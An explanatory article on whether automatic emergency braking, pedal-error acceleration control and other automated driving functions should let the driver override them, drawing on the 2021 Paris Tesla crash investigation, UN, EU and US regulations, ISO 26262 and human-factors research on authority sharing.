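# Which automated driving functions may run without driver override

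## The functions in question and what overriding them means

Many modern cars can brake, steer or limit motor power without a command from the driver. Some of these interventions last a few thousandths of a second and others a whole journey. The driver can override many of them by pressing the accelerator or turning the steering wheel, which ends the intervention. Some engineers and regulators think the driver should always be able to do this. Others would let the car refuse a command in a defined emergency, and some hold that a car that drives itself needs no override for the people inside it.

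A driver may override automatic braking without meaning to, as seems to have happened in Paris on 11 December 2021. BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in its *Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024). An off-duty taxi driver was at the wheel of a Tesla Model 3, going a little under 20 km/h with no cruise control or steering assistance active. His foot was on the accelerator when the car braked hard by itself. The braking lasted about 0.3 seconds, until he pushed the accelerator from about 29% of its travel to about 95%, which cancelled it. He then kept his foot down for some twenty seconds. The car killed a cyclist at 118 km/h and hit street furniture at about 140 km/h, injuring around twenty people. The driver said the car ran away and the brake pedal would not go down. The investigators considered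 an electrical fault but favoured pedal error, because the recorded data contained no press on the brake pedal during the acceleration.

The investigators found no obstacle close enough to justify the braking, so the car probably braked when no collision was coming. But they reasoned that without the override the car would have stopped. BEA-TT therefore recommended that Tesla stop letting the accelerator cancel emergency braking, and that the French government seek a change in the UN rules to withdraw the driver's power to interrupt it. As worded, the second recommendation would leave the driver no way to interrupt the function, although the investigators' reasoning favours keeping steering and braking for that purpose.

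France raised the crash at GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, in September 2025. According to GRVA's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the representative of OICA, the international carmakers' body, replied that pressing the accelerator is one of the ways to suppress unwanted braking. He also wondered whether the braking rules were really the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h in a city. The matter is still open. Germany and Japan proposed an informal group to revise the regulation, and the working party approved the proposal. GRVA's *AEBS* (2026) lists the proposal under January 2026.

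### The functions, from the shortest to the longest

| Function | Length of one intervention | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes, stability control | Milliseconds, many times over | Limits brake pressure at a wheel that is about to lock; brakes single wheels to keep the car on the path the driver is steering |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | About a second | Detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver has not braked enough |
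| Acceleration control for pedal error (ACPE) | About a second | Limits acceleration when the driver seems to have pressed the accelerator by mistake with an obstacle close by |
| Emergency lane keeping, evasive steering | About a second | Steers the car back when it is leaving its lane, or helps steer it round an obstacle |
| Speed assistance, lane changing | Seconds to minutes | Holds or limits speed; moves the car into the next lane |
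| Automated driving system (ADS) | A whole trip | Performs the entire driving task, so that nobody need supervise it while it is active |

On the shortest timescales, cars already override drivers, and few drivers notice. Stability control on the Paris car compared the driver's intended path with the car's actual movement 25 times a second, and braked individual wheels when the two diverged. Anti-lock brakes limit the pressure that reaches each wheel, however hard the driver presses the pedal.

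Drivers can override functions that last seconds or minutes. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front. The driver can go faster by pressing the accelerator, and the function resumes when the driver releases it. Touching the brake turns the function off. Such functions count as driver assistance because the driver remains responsible and must supervise them throughout.

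An ADS changes this arrangement. *Driving dynamics and technical aspects of automated vehicles*, from the German federal road research institute (BASt), states that emergency brake assistants are generally not allowed to overrule humans, whereas automated driving functions must themselves ensure that accidents do not occur. Most of the dispute concerns interventions between these cases, which last long enough for a driver to feel and resist them but often not long enough for the driver to understand them.

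### Why the levels of automation leave momentary functions out

The standard scale of driving automation, in ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. It sorts features by who performs the driving task on a sustained basis: the human, the system, or both together. AEB, stability control and lane keeping assistance intervene only momentarily, when danger threatens, and the driver's role is the same afterwards as before. The two standards bodies therefore exclude these functions from the scale, while granting that they "perform automated functions". As a result, the levels do not settle which of these functions may run without driver override.

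"Role" here means what the design expects of a person, regardless of what that person is actually doing. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Likewise, a driver whose car has just braked automatically has not handed over that role.

This makes sense for a scale of responsibility, but it means that a car's level does not show whether the driver can override its automatic braking. The Paris car had braked hard by itself, although its European certificate of conformity described it as "non-automated". The same hard stop would fall within the scale in a car with an ADS, because crash avoidance is part of that system's ordinary work.

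Shi, Gasser, Seeck and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Principles of Operation Framework* that leaving emergency braking unclassified hides functions with a large effect on road safety. They describe emergency braking as an intensive but discontinuous automation of a single task. Their framework has several principles of operation, including one for sustained automation, one for functions that inform or warn, and one, with its own levels, for functions that intervene briefly in a near-accident. This division is more useful for the question of override because it separates functions by how they act on the controls.

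### How automatic emergency braking works

AEB begins with sensing. The Paris car used cameras and a radar for this. It also had ultrasonic sensors around its body, but Tesla told the investigators that AEB does not use them. In the data Tesla supplied on 2,975 detections of cyclists, the range reached 180 metres straight ahead.

Software then has to classify what the sensors pick up as a car, a motorcycle, a cyclist, a pedestrian or something harmless. This is hard on a narrow street at night. BEA-TT listed the conditions on the avenue d'Ivry that could have confused the system: lights reflecting off the road surface, pedestrians close to the car's path, parked vehicles, and concrete blocks with a reflective covering known to distort radar signals. The investigators could not establish which of these, if any, set off the braking.

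Next comes prediction, for which the basic measure is time to collision (TTC). This is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed:

TTC = distance ÷ closing speed

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 metres per second, with a stationary car 20 metres ahead. The TTC is 20 ÷ 13.9, or about 1.4 seconds. If the car ahead is moving in the same direction at 30 km/h, the closing speed falls to 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, and the same 20 metres give 3.6 seconds. The figure holds only if nothing changes. A driver who is about to pull out round the obstacle has the same TTC as one who has not seen it, and the sensors on the front of the car cannot tell them apart. (The last moment at which braking or steering can still prevent the crash is a separate quantity, and depends on grip and speed as well.)

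If the predicted collision is close enough, the system warns the driver. The original version of *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the United Nations' rules for AEB in cars and vans, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before braking for a car ahead, if the system can anticipate the collision that early. Otherwise, the warning must come immediately after detection. In Paris, the warning and the braking started together. The warning was a brief sound, like a text message alert, and only a passenger in the back heard it.

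*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, distinguishes two forms of automatic braking. The system brakes by itself if the driver has done nothing, and adds force if the driver has braked too weakly. Under the UN regulation, the system must demand a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared, which cuts the speed by 18 km/h every second. On the Paris car, brake pressure rose from zero to 48.9 bar in about 0.16 seconds, and the brake pedal sank by 16 millimetres, probably with no foot on it.

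The last step is releasing the brakes, which the United Nations regulation allows the system to do once the conditions for a collision have gone. On the Tesla, braking that starts below 50 km/h continues until the car stands still. This mattered to the investigation because the Paris car slowed only to about 8 km/h, so something had ended the braking early. The steering movements were too small to have done so, which left the accelerator. The car's log sampled that pedal only once a second, so the press that ended the braking is inferred from the readings before and after it.

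### Where the driver's input enters

A driver can affect this sequence at three points. Before the brakes come on, the driver may respond to the warning by braking or steering, and the system may then no longer predict a collision. The driver may also simply show that he has seen the danger. The UN regulation accepts any "positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency, and gives operating the indicator as an example.

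While the car is braking, the driver can interrupt it, and each manufacturer decides how much force that takes. On the Paris car any one of these inputs was enough, according to BEA-TT:

- an accelerator press beyond 90% of the pedal's travel, or an increase of more than 50% on its position when the braking began;
- a turn of the steering wheel of more than 50 degrees from its position at that moment, or faster than 200 degrees per second;
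- release of the brake pedal half a second or more after the braking began.

Thresholds like these use the strength of an input as evidence that it is deliberate. It often is, but a frightened or confused driver also presses hard. In Paris, the driver pressed the pedal past the threshold without knowing that emergency braking had started or that he had cancelled it.

The third point comes earlier, when the driver disables the function before it is needed. If a car allows this, the UN regulation requires at least two deliberate actions to disable the function, forbids disabling it above 10 km/h, and requires it to turn back on at the next ignition.

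An override is a driver input, by accelerator, brake or steering, that prevents or interrupts what a function is doing at that moment. For example, a driver overrides adaptive cruise control by pressing the accelerator to go faster than it allows.

Switching off means disabling a function in advance, for a trip or longer, as when a driver turns AEB off in a menu before setting out. A driver can also do this unintentionally, because turning off stability control may turn off AEB too. GRVA's *UN R152* (2026), a proposal before the UN working party, would require two deliberate actions in that case too. In everyday usage, people tend not to distinguish switching off from overriding. For example, Démarche numérique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, the French government's form for reporting unwanted braking, lists deactivating the assistance system alongside using the two pedals and the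 steering wheel as ways the driver may have tried to regain control.

In a lock-out, which researchers also call hard protection, the car ignores or reduces the driver's input while the function acts. Anti-lock brakes are a familiar example. A lock-out can also apply to one control and not the others. Under BEA-TT's recommendation to Tesla, the accelerator would no longer cancel emergency braking, but the steering wheel still could.

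A car with soft protection resists the driver's input but yields to a stronger or deliberate one. The Paris car, for example, braked even with the accelerator at about 29%, but released the brakes when the accelerator went beyond 90%.

The line between overriding a system and switching it off is less clear in practice than on paper. After cancelling the braking, the driver steered at the plastic posts beside the cycle lane, hoping they would trigger AEB and stop the car. AEB did not respond because, according to the log, it was still unavailable, so one press of a pedal had in effect switched it off for those seconds.

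False activations give drivers a reason to want an override. A false activation is an intervention when no collision was imminent, and the press calls the braking kind phantom braking. *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, a written question to the French government from National Assembly member Daubié, describes a case from April 2025. A woman's car went from 130 km/h to a standstill within seconds on the A40 motorway, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The account is second-hand. Daubié says that drivers cannot intervene in time in such events. If that is right, an override may be of no use even where one exists.

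### Four candidate criteria

Four criteria could decide which functions a driver should be unable to overrule.

- Time: whether the driver can still perceive the situation, decide and act before the intervention has to take effect.
- Reliability: whether the car or the driver is more often wrong when the two disagree.
- Kind of decision: whether the function is averting an imminent collision or making a discretionary decision, a choice such as route, cruising speed or overtaking that has more than one acceptable answer and leaves time to choose.
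- Place: whether the type of road and the location, from a motorway to a car park, change which functions qualify.

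## The view that the driver must always be able to overrule the car

People who hold this view accept that a car may warn, brake or steer on its own, as long as the driver can stop it at any moment. In most emergencies this condition makes no difference, because the driver either wants the car to do what it is doing or has not noticed the danger. It matters when the driver wants the car to do something else, and supporters of the view think the car should then follow the driver's input.

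One reason for this view is that the law still treats the person at the wheel as the driver while driver assistance is running, and courts and insurers look to that person first after a crash. Suppose a car stops on a level crossing because it treats the closed barrier ahead as an obstacle, and then ignores the accelerator while a train approaches. The driver would have to answer for the car being there even though he had tried to move it, and the manufacturer would have made the decision without bearing the liability that usually comes with it.

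The argument has limits. A legislature could remove much of the unfairness by making the manufacturer liable for whatever happens while the car ignores the driver. Taken literally, the argument also rules out anti-lock brakes, which hardly anyone regards as unjust. It still supports requiring anyone who removes the override to settle who is responsible for what happens while the driver can't use it.

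### What the driver can see

Drivers often have information that sensors lack about whether a nearby object is meant to be there. Carmakers gave examples when they asked for a manual off-switch under the US braking standard, and NHTSA (2024) lists them in its reply: a support car following a few metres behind the riders in a cycle race, cars in a parade moving slowly among pedestrians, a canoe on the roof that overhangs the windscreen, and a snowplough blade in front of the bumper.

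NHTSA answered that a well-designed system will detect equipment such as a roof rack and deactivate itself. This solution works better for the canoe than for the parade. Software can learn to recognise a canoe by its fixed shape and position, but a parade is safe because everyone there expects the cars to come close.

Regulators already test for scenes that a driver would read correctly and a sensor might not. In a test for lorries and buses in UNECE's *Regulation No 131 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2014), the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart, and it must neither warn nor brake. The US standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, includes a test with a steel plate of the sort that road crews lay over a trench. The plate is 25 millimetres thick and harmless to drive over. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency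 braking systems for light vehicles*, a continuously updated online version of the US federal regulations, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. (One g is 9.8 metres per second squared.)

The UN rules for cars go further and rely on the driver's judgement. Under the original text of Regulation 152, designers must avoid automatic braking in situations where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. The same text sets performance targets for dry roads and reasonable light, with the car and the obstacle almost in line. Even then, the targets allow an unladen car approaching a stationary car at 60 km/h to hit it at 35 km/h. The drafters acknowledged that systems cannot perform this well in all conditions.

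Defenders of override can fairly conclude that the function has known weaknesses and that the driver has to deal with them. But if the system brakes too weakly in the rain, the driver needs to brake harder, and nobody proposes to prevent that. The case for letting the driver cancel the braking rests instead on the risk that the system brakes when there is no need.

### The driver as a safeguard against faults

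Engineers have a formal version of the argument that the driver is the last safeguard. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires developers to rate every hazard that a malfunction could cause on the severity of the possible harm, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm). Together, the ratings determine how rigorously the developer must design and test the function, on a scale from A to D, with D the most demanding.

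People sometimes summarise this by saying that a hazard counts as less severe if the driver can control it. Strictly, the severity rating stays the same and the required level falls. For a malfunction that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, the standard gives these results:

| Controllability | Share of drivers who can avoid the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simple | 99% or more | B |
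| C2, normal | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible | Less than 90% | D |

A fault could make a car brake hard on a clear motorway. If the driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator, the developer may be able to claim C2 or C1. Without that override, the developer probably has to assume C3 and build the function to level D. An override can therefore make a function cheaper and easier to approve, and removing it from an existing design may mean redoing the safety analysis.

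The developer still has to show that drivers can cope, which is difficult. A test would need 29 drivers in a row with no failures to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers avoid the harm, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. Showing that at least 99% avoid it, with the same confidence, would take 299 drivers. The fault would also have to surprise the test drivers, as it does real drivers. Sudden braking also puts the driver behind at risk, and that driver cannot use the override.

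Controllability also gives only limited support to a universal right to override. The method allows a lock-out but requires it to meet a higher engineering standard, which a manufacturer willing to build to level D could meet. An override can also cause harm. A developer who lets the accelerator cancel emergency braking has to consider that a driver may press it by mistake, as the driver in Paris probably did.

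### The German Ethics Commission

In 2017, the German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published twenty rules. Supporters of driver override can cite the sixth, which calls it ethically questionable for the state to require people to use fully automated transport, or to make it practically unavoidable, if this entails "submission to technological imperatives". The commission objected to reducing a person to a mere element in a network.

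The same rule begins with an opposing point, that society may have an ethical duty to introduce more highly automated systems, especially ones with automated collision prevention, if they can reduce harm. So the commission objects to compulsory full automation, while the collision prevention it favours is close to the function in dispute here. Blocking the accelerator for one second in front of a pedestrian does not obviously submit anyone to technology in the commission's sense, though a car that decided when, where and how its owner may travel would come much closer to doing so. The rule firmly supports a driver's freedom over whole journeys but gives little support to a right to interrupt emergency braking.

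### What the Vienna Convention requires

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic appears to be the legal basis for this view. Article 8(5) requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times, and Article 13(1) requires the driver to have it under control in all circumstances. Once cars began to brake and steer by themselves, governments had to decide whether this was compatible with the driver's duties.

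Paragraph 5bis of Article 8, in force since 23 March 2016, gives systems that influence the way a vehicle is driven two ways to comply. A system complies if it meets the international technical rules on how such systems are built, fitted and used, which in practice means the UN vehicle regulations. A system that does not meet those rules still complies if the driver can either override it or switch it off.

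That "or" permits a good deal. A manufacturer could sell a system that ignores the driver completely while it acts, provided that the driver can disable it in a menu before setting out. The driver in an emergency would have no say, and the Convention would be satisfied. For systems that meet the UN regulations, paragraph 5bis requires neither an override nor an off-switch. (A separate article, 34bis, covers automated driving systems.)

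So the Convention does not give drivers a right to overrule the car. For emergency braking, that right comes from the technical regulations, which governments can change by a vote in the UN's vehicle regulation forum without amending the treaty. The Convention also does not bind the United States or China, both large car markets, because neither has ratified it.

### The UN and European rules

UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts the work on vehicle regulations, states the principle of override in its introduction to Regulation 131. During any action by the system, the driver can take control through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the end of its travel (a kick-down). The introduction is for information only, and the binding rule comes later in the text.

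The 2014 text requires the system to give the driver a means of interrupting the emergency braking phase. The manufacturer may choose whether to let the driver interrupt the warning that comes before it, unless the car warns by braking briefly, in which case the driver must be able to interrupt that too. The drafters evidently wanted drivers to be able to override interventions that affect the vehicle's motion, but did not consider this necessary for warnings such as beeps.

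For cars and vans, the original United Nations text requires a way for the driver to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Under both regulations, the manufacturer gives the testing body a list of the driver actions that interrupt them, and the testing body attaches the list to its report. Neither text requires the list to include the accelerator. On a natural reading, Tesla could follow the French investigators' recommendation and stop the accelerator from cancelling emergency braking, as long as the steering wheel or another control still cancelled it. The UN rules would need to change only to allow a car that gave the driver no way to interrupt the system.

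It would also need a change in European Union law. Article 7 of the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires cars and vans to have emergency braking and emergency lane keeping, and requires that the driver can override both. The driver must also be able to switch them off, but only one at a time and by a sequence of actions, and each must be on again the next time the car is started. The regulation in effect requires both an override and a way to switch the system off, while the Vienna Convention accepts either.

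UN Regulation 79 requires that the driver be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action. For systems that correct the car's path or keep it in lane, it caps the force needed at the wheel to override them at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. The EU's detailed 2021 rule on emergency lane keeping sets the same limit.

The new UN working group on emergency braking could in principle revisit the driver's power to interrupt the braking. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the draft agenda for the group's September 2026 meeting covers accident data, existing regulations and technologies, and performance requirements for pedestrians at night. Driver override is not a separate item, but the group might discuss it when reviewing the existing regulations.

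### The United States and China

American regulators have taken almost the opposite approach to the Europeans. FMVSS 127 has strict rules about switching AEB off, but its requirements for the system include no rule about overriding it.

The standard covers light vehicles, up to a gross weight rating of 4,536 kilograms. AEB must work at speeds above 10 and below 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and above 10 and below 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The original UN rules for cars require it to be active between 10 and 60 km/h for a vehicle ahead, whereas the American range includes motorway speeds. At those speeds a false activation is more dangerous, and the ability to override it may be more valuable.

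The standard's stated purpose may explain why it has no override clause. It aims to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers brake too weakly or not at all. Its designers had in mind a driver who does too little, and such a driver is not trying to overrule the car.

In the tests with a stationary or slower vehicle ahead, the test driver fully releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on. In some runs the brake pedal is then pressed about one second after the warning, and in others it is not pressed at all. According to the eCFR, the car must avoid contact in both cases. Because the driver never presses the accelerator harder in these tests, a car that cancels its automatic braking when the driver floors the accelerator and a car that keeps braking could both pass.

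The manufacturer may not provide a control that puts AEB into a mode in which it no longer meets the requirements. An accelerator press that cancels one episode of braking does not obviously create such a mode, so the ban seems to let the manufacturer decide whether to allow this override. As exceptions to the ban, police vehicles may have a secure off-switch, and AEB may switch off in low-range four-wheel drive, in a towing mode, or when the driver activates another system that interferes with it. AEB must return to its normal mode when the ignition is next turned on, except after certain off-road settings.

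Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow an ordinary off-switch for AEB, with several steps to prevent accidental use. Volkswagen supplied European data covering over 12 million trips by more than 30,000 cars that met UN Regulation 152. Only 0.2% of the cars, about 60, had AEB switched off more than ten times. The carmakers concluded that an off-switch would do little harm. NHTSA refused because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States, and nobody had shown that American drivers would behave the same way.

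Volkswagen's figures are weaker evidence for the carmakers' position than they appear. If hardly anyone uses the switch, neither allowing it nor banning it would do much harm. The figures also don't show how often drivers overrule a car while it is braking. A driver who never opens the settings menu may still want to press the accelerator when the car brakes for a shadow.

Since then, the main question about the standard has been when it should take effect. The carmakers' trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes the case as on hold since that February. The codified text of August 2026 still applied the standard to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In November 2026, the regulator proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s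 Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as already made, but it is a proposal open for public comment. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and set a procedure for checking that the car detects faults. The agency also asked for data on false braking, which could reopen the question of driver override.

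China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China had also published a national AEB standard, in December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The record of that session gives no details of the standard, including whether a driver can override the system.

### Making an override deliberate

Under this view, an override is useful only if it expresses what the driver wants. A knee against the steering wheel, or a foot on the wrong pedal, should not count as a decision. Designers therefore set thresholds for driver input, but lowering them lets more accidental inputs override the car, and raising them makes the car more likely to resist a driver who is right.

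Regulators have handled the two main controls differently. For steering, the driver must never need more than 50 newtons of force to override the car. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a torque of 9.5 newton metres, which most adults can manage with one hand. A draft of Regulation 79 required designers to suppress "excessive" steering by the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016) records that OICA, the carmakers' international body, proposed objective thresholds of this kind to ensure that drivers could override the steering safely.

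The UN texts on braking set neither a maximum nor a minimum for how hard a driver must press the accelerator to override the function. On the Paris car, the manufacturer set its own minimum so that a foot merely resting on the pedal would not count as an override. The limit on steering effort ensures that the driver can overpower the function, while a minimum for the accelerator helps prevent the driver from overriding it by mistake. A complete rule would require enough effort to show intent, but no more than a frightened person can supply.

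The deeper difficulty is that a kick-down may not show that the driver is aware of the emergency, which his action should indicate under Regulation 152. It is reasonable evidence of awareness if he has seen the obstacle and wants to accelerate past it, but no evidence if he has mistaken the accelerator for the brake. In that case, the harder he tries to stop, the more clearly he seems to want to accelerate. Raising the threshold from 90% of the pedal's travel to 95% would not have helped in Paris, where the driver reached about 95%.

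A better test would consider the form of the input as well as its strength. The car could require the driver to release the accelerator and press it again, or to steer while pressing it. This would still be soft protection, compatible with the view that the driver must always prevail, because a driver who persists gets his way. But a second press might take half a second, and the whole intervention often lasts only about one second. Anyone who insists on an instant override has to accept that drivers will sometimes trigger it by mistake.

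The test for switching a system off can be stricter, because the driver has time. But the original text of Regulation 152 requires two actions only when the driver disables AEB directly. If turning off stability control, perhaps to get out of snow, also turns off AEB, the regulation treats that as automatic deactivation, so a driver could lose emergency braking without having thought about it.

The 2026 amendment is meant to close this gap by extending the rule to that case. GRVA sent the change to the current version of the regulation forward for a vote in June 2026. In April it also received a parallel proposal for the two older versions, and it lists that proposal as under formal review. Under the change, the driver can still switch both functions off, but someone who wants the wheels to spin in snow is less likely to drive home without automatic braking.

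## The view that the car may refuse a driver's command in a defined emergency

A car that requires a firmer or more deliberate input still obeys the driver, even when the driver is pressing the wrong pedal. Some researchers and regulators would let the car briefly refuse such a command if obeying it would cause a crash. They would allow this lock-out only in emergencies that the rules define in advance, and would let the driver override everything else. The French investigators made a similar recommendation to Tesla, that the accelerator should no longer cancel emergency braking.

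### Matching the automation to the task

Research on pilots and control-room operators supplied much of the theory. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it ignores the person.

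A collision warning automates the gathering and analysis of information and leaves the rest to the driver, whereas AEB automates all four stages. The UN rules require AEB to act at once but let the driver interrupt it. The scale has no level for this, and the closest match is level 7. If AEB locked the driver out, it would come close to level 10 for about a second.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would choose the level of automation first by its effect on people, such as whether they still follow what is happening and keep their skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong decision could do. They generally advise against fully automating decisions that could do serious harm if wrong, because a person who has stopped following events copes badly when the machine fails. They make an exception when people have no time to respond. For example, a nuclear reactor automatically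 inserts its control rods when it detects certain serious faults.

That exception covers emergency braking when the driver does nothing. It less clearly covers braking when the driver is pressing the accelerator, because the reactor's operators are not giving a contrary command.

### Inagaki and Sheridan's argument

Sheridan returned to the problem with Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) asked whether a machine may take authority from a driver on its own initiative. They call a handover between driver and machine a trading of authority. Inagaki (2018), in *権限共有と権限委譲* ("Sharing and trading of authority"), gives the everyday example of a driver who turns off adaptive cruise control to let another car in, then turns it on again. Nobody objects to that, because the driver decides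 both times, but there is dispute about handovers that the machine decides.

The 2012 paper distinguishes two kinds of driver error. A driver may fail to do what the situation requires, as when a distracted driver doesn't brake after the car ahead slows sharply. A driver may also do what the situation rules out, such as starting to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. In either case, the computer can warn the driver or act. To stop a lane change, it can stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection) or temporarily ignore the driver's steering (hard protection).

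The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The computer sometimes misjudges the traffic, and sometimes misjudges what the driver is doing.
- Those two errors are statistically independent.
- Once the computer has decided to warn, brake or resist, the equipment does so reliably.
- Drivers do not always respond to a warning, and need time when they do.

Let *s* be the probability that the computer recognises a dangerous situation, and *b* the probability that it correctly detects what the driver is doing or failing to do. Let *r* be the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning, and *g* the probability that the driver gives up the lane change after feeling the wheel stiffen. The last column of the table uses the invented values *s* = 0.95, *b* = 0.99, *r* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.9 to show the size of the effect.

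| Response to a dangerous lane change | Probability of preventing the crash | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *s* × *b* × *r* | 75% |
| Soft protection | *s* × *b* × *g* | 85% |
| Hard protection | *s* × *b* | 94% |

The braking case has the same form. A warning prevents the crash with probability *s* × *b* × *r*, and automatic braking with probability *s* × *b*. Since *r* and *g* cannot exceed 1, a car that acts regardless of the driver is at least as likely to prevent the crash as one that relies on the driver, even if its computer is imperfect.

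That result follows almost directly from the set-up, and the harder problem is the harm that mistakes cause. If the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one with probability *f*, it intervenes wrongly in a safe lane change with probability *b* × *f*, whichever response the designers chose. A mistaken warning annoys the driver, and a driver can push through a wrongly stiffened wheel, but hard protection prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan note that needless automatic braking may lead to a rear-end collision.

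The model may understate the harm of blocking a lane change, because it defines "safe" only by the traffic in the lane the driver wants to enter. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead, the next lane is empty, and the computer wrongly detects a car in it. Hard protection would then keep the driver heading toward the lorry. The model also leaves out how often drivers make safe and dangerous lane changes, and without those frequencies nobody can say whether hard protection would prevent more crashes than it caused.

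Another weak point is that the two judgements may not be independent. A camera that watches the road and a sensor on the brake pedal probably fail separately, but a fault in the computer that reads them could affect both judgements at once.

Timing strengthens this argument, because a system that brakes automatically can wait longer before deciding than one that warns the driver, and so may be wrong less often. Waiting reduces false alarms because the computer collects more information. A late warning leaves the driver less time to react, whereas automatic braking can start as soon as the computer decides.

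A modern car reliably detects whether the driver is braking. Stopping a lane change early is much harder, because the computer has to infer the driver's intention from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and people also look in their mirrors for other reasons.

Inagaki and Sheridan also answer the complaint that a lock-out leaves drivers liable for what they could not prevent. They suggest that a driver with full authority but only half a second to use it is in much the same position, and that it may be unwise to hold drivers responsible merely because the designers gave them all the authority. This doesn't settle who should be liable when the machine is wrong.

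In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept hard protection against a lane change, although it prevented crashes better than a warning. The computer made no errors, so the drivers were not reacting to false activations. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept help with something they have failed to do but resent being stopped from doing something they want to do. They propose letting the driver take back authority, as soft protection does, and suggest that this may also suit automatic braking that turns out to be wrong. They therefore defend letting the car act without a command, but do not recommend that it ignore the driver as a general rule.

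Pedal error doesn't quite fit the conjecture. The driver has failed to brake and is also pressing the accelerator, which the situation rules out. But he is trying to stop, so a car that ignores the accelerator doesn't prevent him from doing anything he wants to do.

### Control without live input

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a reason to think that a driver whose command the car refuses in a defined emergency has not lost control in the sense that matters. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) takes the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and sets two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at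 least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and to appreciate that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires the system to act on an input the moment it arrives. A driver who stamps on the accelerator while trying to stop has given a command that contradicts his own reasons, so a car that ignores the pedal tracks those reasons better than one that responds to it. A live control also does not guarantee meaningful control, because a person may use it without realizing, as the driver in Paris did.

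The difficulty is that drivers sometimes intend the command the car would refuse. A driver might accelerate towards a man standing in front of the car because he is pointing a gun at her. To the sensors, she would look like a driver who has confused the pedals. A fixed lock-out would fail the tracking condition here because it cannot respond to her reason. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in a 2020 paper on cars that can switch between manual and automated driving, distinguish reasons close to the action, such as an intention to turn now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely. The distinction describes the conflict well, but designers must still decide in advance which reason the car should follow. A lock-out is easier to justify where the two kinds of reason almost never conflict, so designers need to look for situations in which hardly anyone would give the command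 on purpose.

### Pedal error under UN Regulation 175

Regulators have written a rule for one such emergency, in which the driver fully presses the accelerator one metre from a wall. The UN working party on automated vehicles took up Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE) in September 2022, when Japan proposed common requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022), Japan's representative reported that drivers aged 75 and over were more often involved in accidents caused by pressing the accelerator instead of the brake.

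UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* gives more of the reasoning. Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal, and the share of drivers over 75 was set to rise from 4% in 2009 to more than 9% by the mid-2020s. Sales of automatics are also growing worldwide, and seven out of eight pedal errors in British crash data involved an automatic. The British figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of cars on the road were automatics, but automatics are plausibly more prone to these crashes, because a driver who presses the wrong pedal in a manual car can still disconnect the engine with the clutch.

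In response to the proposal, Germany's representative said that such systems would need regulation because they might override the driver. OICA, the carmakers' body, said that regulators had so far not accepted overrides by simpler systems such as AEB, and therefore not by ACPE. France asked about false positives, and Sweden asked whether the AEB rules could deal with the problem instead.

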